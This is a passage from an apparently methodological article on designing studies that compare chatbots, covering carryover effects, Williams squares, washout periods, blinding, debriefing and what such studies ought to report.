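*Principled analysis of crossover designs* proves that researchers who include all four sequences can estimate every second-period effect and every carryover effect without bias, as long as people's ratings don't depend on what they will use later. But none of those second-period effects applies to people who haven't yet used any of the systems.

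Ho and Min recommend a similar design, in which a new random draw decides each person's second condition. This removed the bias in their simulation, but they assumed that the first condition changes the second outcome by the same amount whichever condition comes second. That assumption fails in the trust example, where using A first raises B's rating but does not change A's.

Statisticians distinguish a treatment's carryover onto itself from its carryover onto a different treatment. Koner (2024), in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*, notes that the basic model treats the two as equal, which is often unrealistic. Koner's example from consumer surveys resembles transfer between chatbots. People who intensely dislike one product are likely to give the next a below-average rating, and the influence fades as they rate more products.

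Adding sequences doesn't make carryover easy to detect. With 50 people in each sequence and the same spread of ratings as before, the estimate of the average effect of history would have a standard error of 0.21 points on the 7-point scale, so the study would reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 points or more. The first-period comparison loses no precision, because it still uses all 200 people.

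Repeating a condition also helps when the order has to stay fixed. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered questions alone and then with AI, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. A randomly chosen group worked alone twice before using AI, which let the researchers estimate how performance changed without AI. Adjusting for this change indicated that the main results had somewhat underestimated the benefit of AI.

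### Re-randomising after a harmless condition

Ho and Min also propose a selective version for studies in which one condition probably has no carryover. Everyone is randomly assigned a first condition, but only people who started with the condition unlikely to cause carryover are randomly assigned again. In a drug trial, these would be the people who took the placebo.

A persuasion study could give 100 people a persuasive chat and another 100 a neutral chat about travel. The researchers would then randomly split the neutral-chat group, giving 50 people a persuasive chat and 50 another neutral one. Combining the results from both periods would reduce the standard error by about 18% compared with using the first period alone, if answers varied equally in both.

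This works only if the neutral chat doesn't affect the outcome researchers want to measure. Talking about travel is unlikely to change anyone's view of a carbon tax, but it may well change how much they trust chatbots. The design is therefore better for comparing persuasion with a control than for comparing trust in two chatbots. Ho and Min warn against using it to compare a new treatment with an existing one, since both may have lasting effects.

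### Ordering four or more systems

Four systems can be shown in 24 possible orders. Researchers often use a Latin square, a small set of orders in which each system appears once in each position. A Latin square can still be badly unbalanced in which system follows which. In the set ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, B comes straight after A in every order except the one that starts with B.

A Williams square is a Latin square that avoids this problem. One example for four models is:

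| Group | Chat 1 | Chat 2 | Chat 3 | Chat 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each model comes straight after every other model exactly once. The next table shows which group provides each pairing.

| Model being rated | After A | After B | After C | After D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Never | Group 3 | Group 2 | Group 4 |
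| B | Group 1 | Never | Group 4 | Group 3 |
| C | Group 4 | Group 2 | Never | Group 1 |
| D | Group 2 | Group 1 | Group 3 | Never |

*Bayesian Crossover Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2016) considers 24 Latin squares for four treatments. Only six are Williams squares, so a Latin square picked at random will usually lack a Williams square's balance. One Williams square is enough for an even number of treatments, but *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2017) explains that an odd number needs two. A study of nine chatbot variants would therefore need 18 orders.

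As the "never" cells show, some imbalance remains, because A's ratings include carryover from B, C and D, while B's include carryover from A, C and D. Suppose that A frustrates people so much that they rate the next model 4 points lower, and that the other three models have no carryover. B, C and D each lose 4 points in one of their four positions, or 1 point on average, and A loses nothing. The comparison among B, C and D is fair, but A looks 1 point better against each of them than it should.

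Analysts can estimate and subtract this kind of carryover, because the model someone is rating no longer determines which one came before. Alternatively, each group can repeat its last model in a fifth chat, giving the orders ABDCC, BCADD, CDBAA and DACBB. Every model then follows every model once, including itself, which removes A's unfair advantage. Koner calls designs with this property strongly balanced.

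Neither method fully removes contrast. In the trust example, contrast moved a rating 4 points away from the previous system's when the true difference was 6. If contrast were always two-thirds of the true difference, the average ratings from a Williams square would exaggerate every gap by two-thirds. A true gap of 6 points would appear as 10, as it did with two systems, and adding the fifth chat would reduce it only to 9.2. Ratings from the first chat alone would give the correct 6 points, though with less precision.

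A Williams square also leaves chats two or more places back unbalanced. In the square above, A comes two places before B and D but never two places before C. *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* describes how to balance all earlier treatments, which takes 12 orders for four models. *Roman and Vatican Crossover Designs* (2019) gives more designs that extend the balance beyond neighbouring treatments.

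A simpler precaution is to randomly assign the models to letters each time researchers reuse the square. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) uses this approach in studies where AI models, instead of people, do the rating.

### Blocking particular kinds of carryover

A washout long enough to remove most leftover attitude change could take months and still leave people suspicious. Participants also drop out during long gaps. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 68 people enrolled to do annotation work with and without AI, in sessions 28 days apart. Seven of the 34 assigned to start without AI missed the second session, as did 10 of the 34 assigned to start with it. The analysis included the 51 who completed both sessions, but a comparison of first sessions could also have used data from people who never returned. The researchers found no significant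 carryover (p = 0.554), but a study this small could easily miss it.

Discussing a different issue in each period prevents leftover opinions, repeated arguments and the wish to stay consistent from affecting the second result. It doesn't stop people from becoming suspicious or transferring their trust from one system to the next. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) divided 60 problems into four separate sets for its human experiment so that nobody met the same problem in two tasks. In a persuasion study, changing the issue adds noise because people change their minds more easily on some issues than on others.

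Researchers should also randomise which issue comes first. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), people inspected one document in the first period and another a week later, and had ChatGPT's help in only one period. If ChatGPT was more useful for the second document, the difference between periods would look just like carryover.

Hiding the models' names keeps people from rating them on a developer's reputation, or from scoring the newer version higher because they expect it to be better. However, identical unnamed chat windows may lead people to transfer more trust from one system to the next. Researchers could hide the names but tell participants that the systems are different, although this makes the comparison more obvious. This suggestion is an inference from how people respond to AI failures and supposed updates, and it appears not to have been tested directly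 in chatbot comparisons. Results from studies that hide the names may also not apply to customers, who usually know which product they are using.

Researchers can wait until after the last measurement to reveal any deception, so that the debriefing doesn't make people warier of the next chatbot. The delay leaves participants with false beliefs for longer. An hour may be acceptable, but several months would be hard to justify, especially if a chatbot has given someone bad health or financial advice. Researchers also have to debrief people who drop out. If they measure real donations, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, they don't have to reveal that a charity was fake.

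Each time a developer tests a new version, it can recruit new people and randomly assign them to that version or the old one during the same weeks. Press coverage and growing familiarity with chatbots then affect both groups. If growing comfort with chatbots explained the whole rise from 60 to 66 in the earlier example, a September group using the old version would also rate it 66. Recruiting new people also avoids carryover from earlier rounds of testing, though some of them will have used the old version at home.

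The drawback of running both groups is that half the participants test a model the developer has already studied. The developer also has to keep the old version available and unchanged, which is harder when people use their own accounts. Participants in the requirements study used models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, depending on their subscriptions and usage limits, so "with ChatGPT" didn't refer to the same model for everyone.

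### When carryover is part of the question

A developer planning an upgrade may care more about how existing users react than about what newcomers think. Researchers can measure that reaction by starting everyone on the old version (A) and then moving a random half to the new one (B). In the trust example, people who switch would rate B at 70, and people who stay would rate A at 60. The 10-point difference overstates B's lead among newcomers but correctly describes the upgrade's effect on existing users. Ratings over the following weeks would show whether the gain lasts once the people who switched have got used to B.

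Researchers can answer other questions by comparing whole sequences. Bojinov and colleagues define effects as differences between two treatment paths, such as using B in every period versus using A in every period. This would suit a company deciding which model to offer customers for the next six months. With two systems, the number of possible paths doubles with each period, from 4 with two periods to 64 with six, so most studies can compare only a few.

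Comparing the order A-then-B with B-then-A can show which works better, but only if both groups answer the same question at the end. In the trust example, people who finish with B rate it 70 and people who finish with A rate it 56, so the 14-point difference mixes the effect of order with the difference between the systems. A persuasion study avoids this by asking everyone about the same policy. In the earlier persuasion example, people ended up 11.5 points from where they began if the strong model came last and 9.5 points if it came first. A campaign using both models would gain 2 points by finishing with the strong one.

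### Choosing a design and reporting it

| Research question | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| Which chatbot do newcomers trust more? | One chatbot per person, or a within-subject study with the first period as the main analysis |
| Which chatbot is more persuasive? | One chatbot per person, with opinions measured before and after and a neutral chat as the control |
| Does using A change how people rate B? | Random assignment to AA, AB, BA or BB |
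| How do people rate several models after trying them all? | A Williams square, with first-chat ratings reported separately |
| Is the new version better for new users? | Old and new versions tested at the same time on newly recruited people |
| How will existing users react to an upgrade? | Everyone starts with the old version, then a random half switches |
| Which order of two models works better? | AB against BA, with the same final question for everyone |

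*Principles and Guidelines* warns that studies of how AI affects human performance often omit basic details, such as the model version, prompts and interface. For a study that compares AI systems, readers need the following information to judge the risk of carryover:

- the main analysis, whether the researchers chose it before seeing the data, and whether it uses only the first period
- every order in the study, the number of people who started and finished each one, and the time between conversations
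- the average rating of each system in each period, with its standard error
- the first-period and pooled estimates, and the carryover gap in scale points that would overturn the pooled result
- the exact model versions, hidden instructions and settings, with dates and any changes during the study
- what participants knew about the systems and the comparison, and when the debriefing took place
- participants' earlier use of the same models, including in previous studies by the same team
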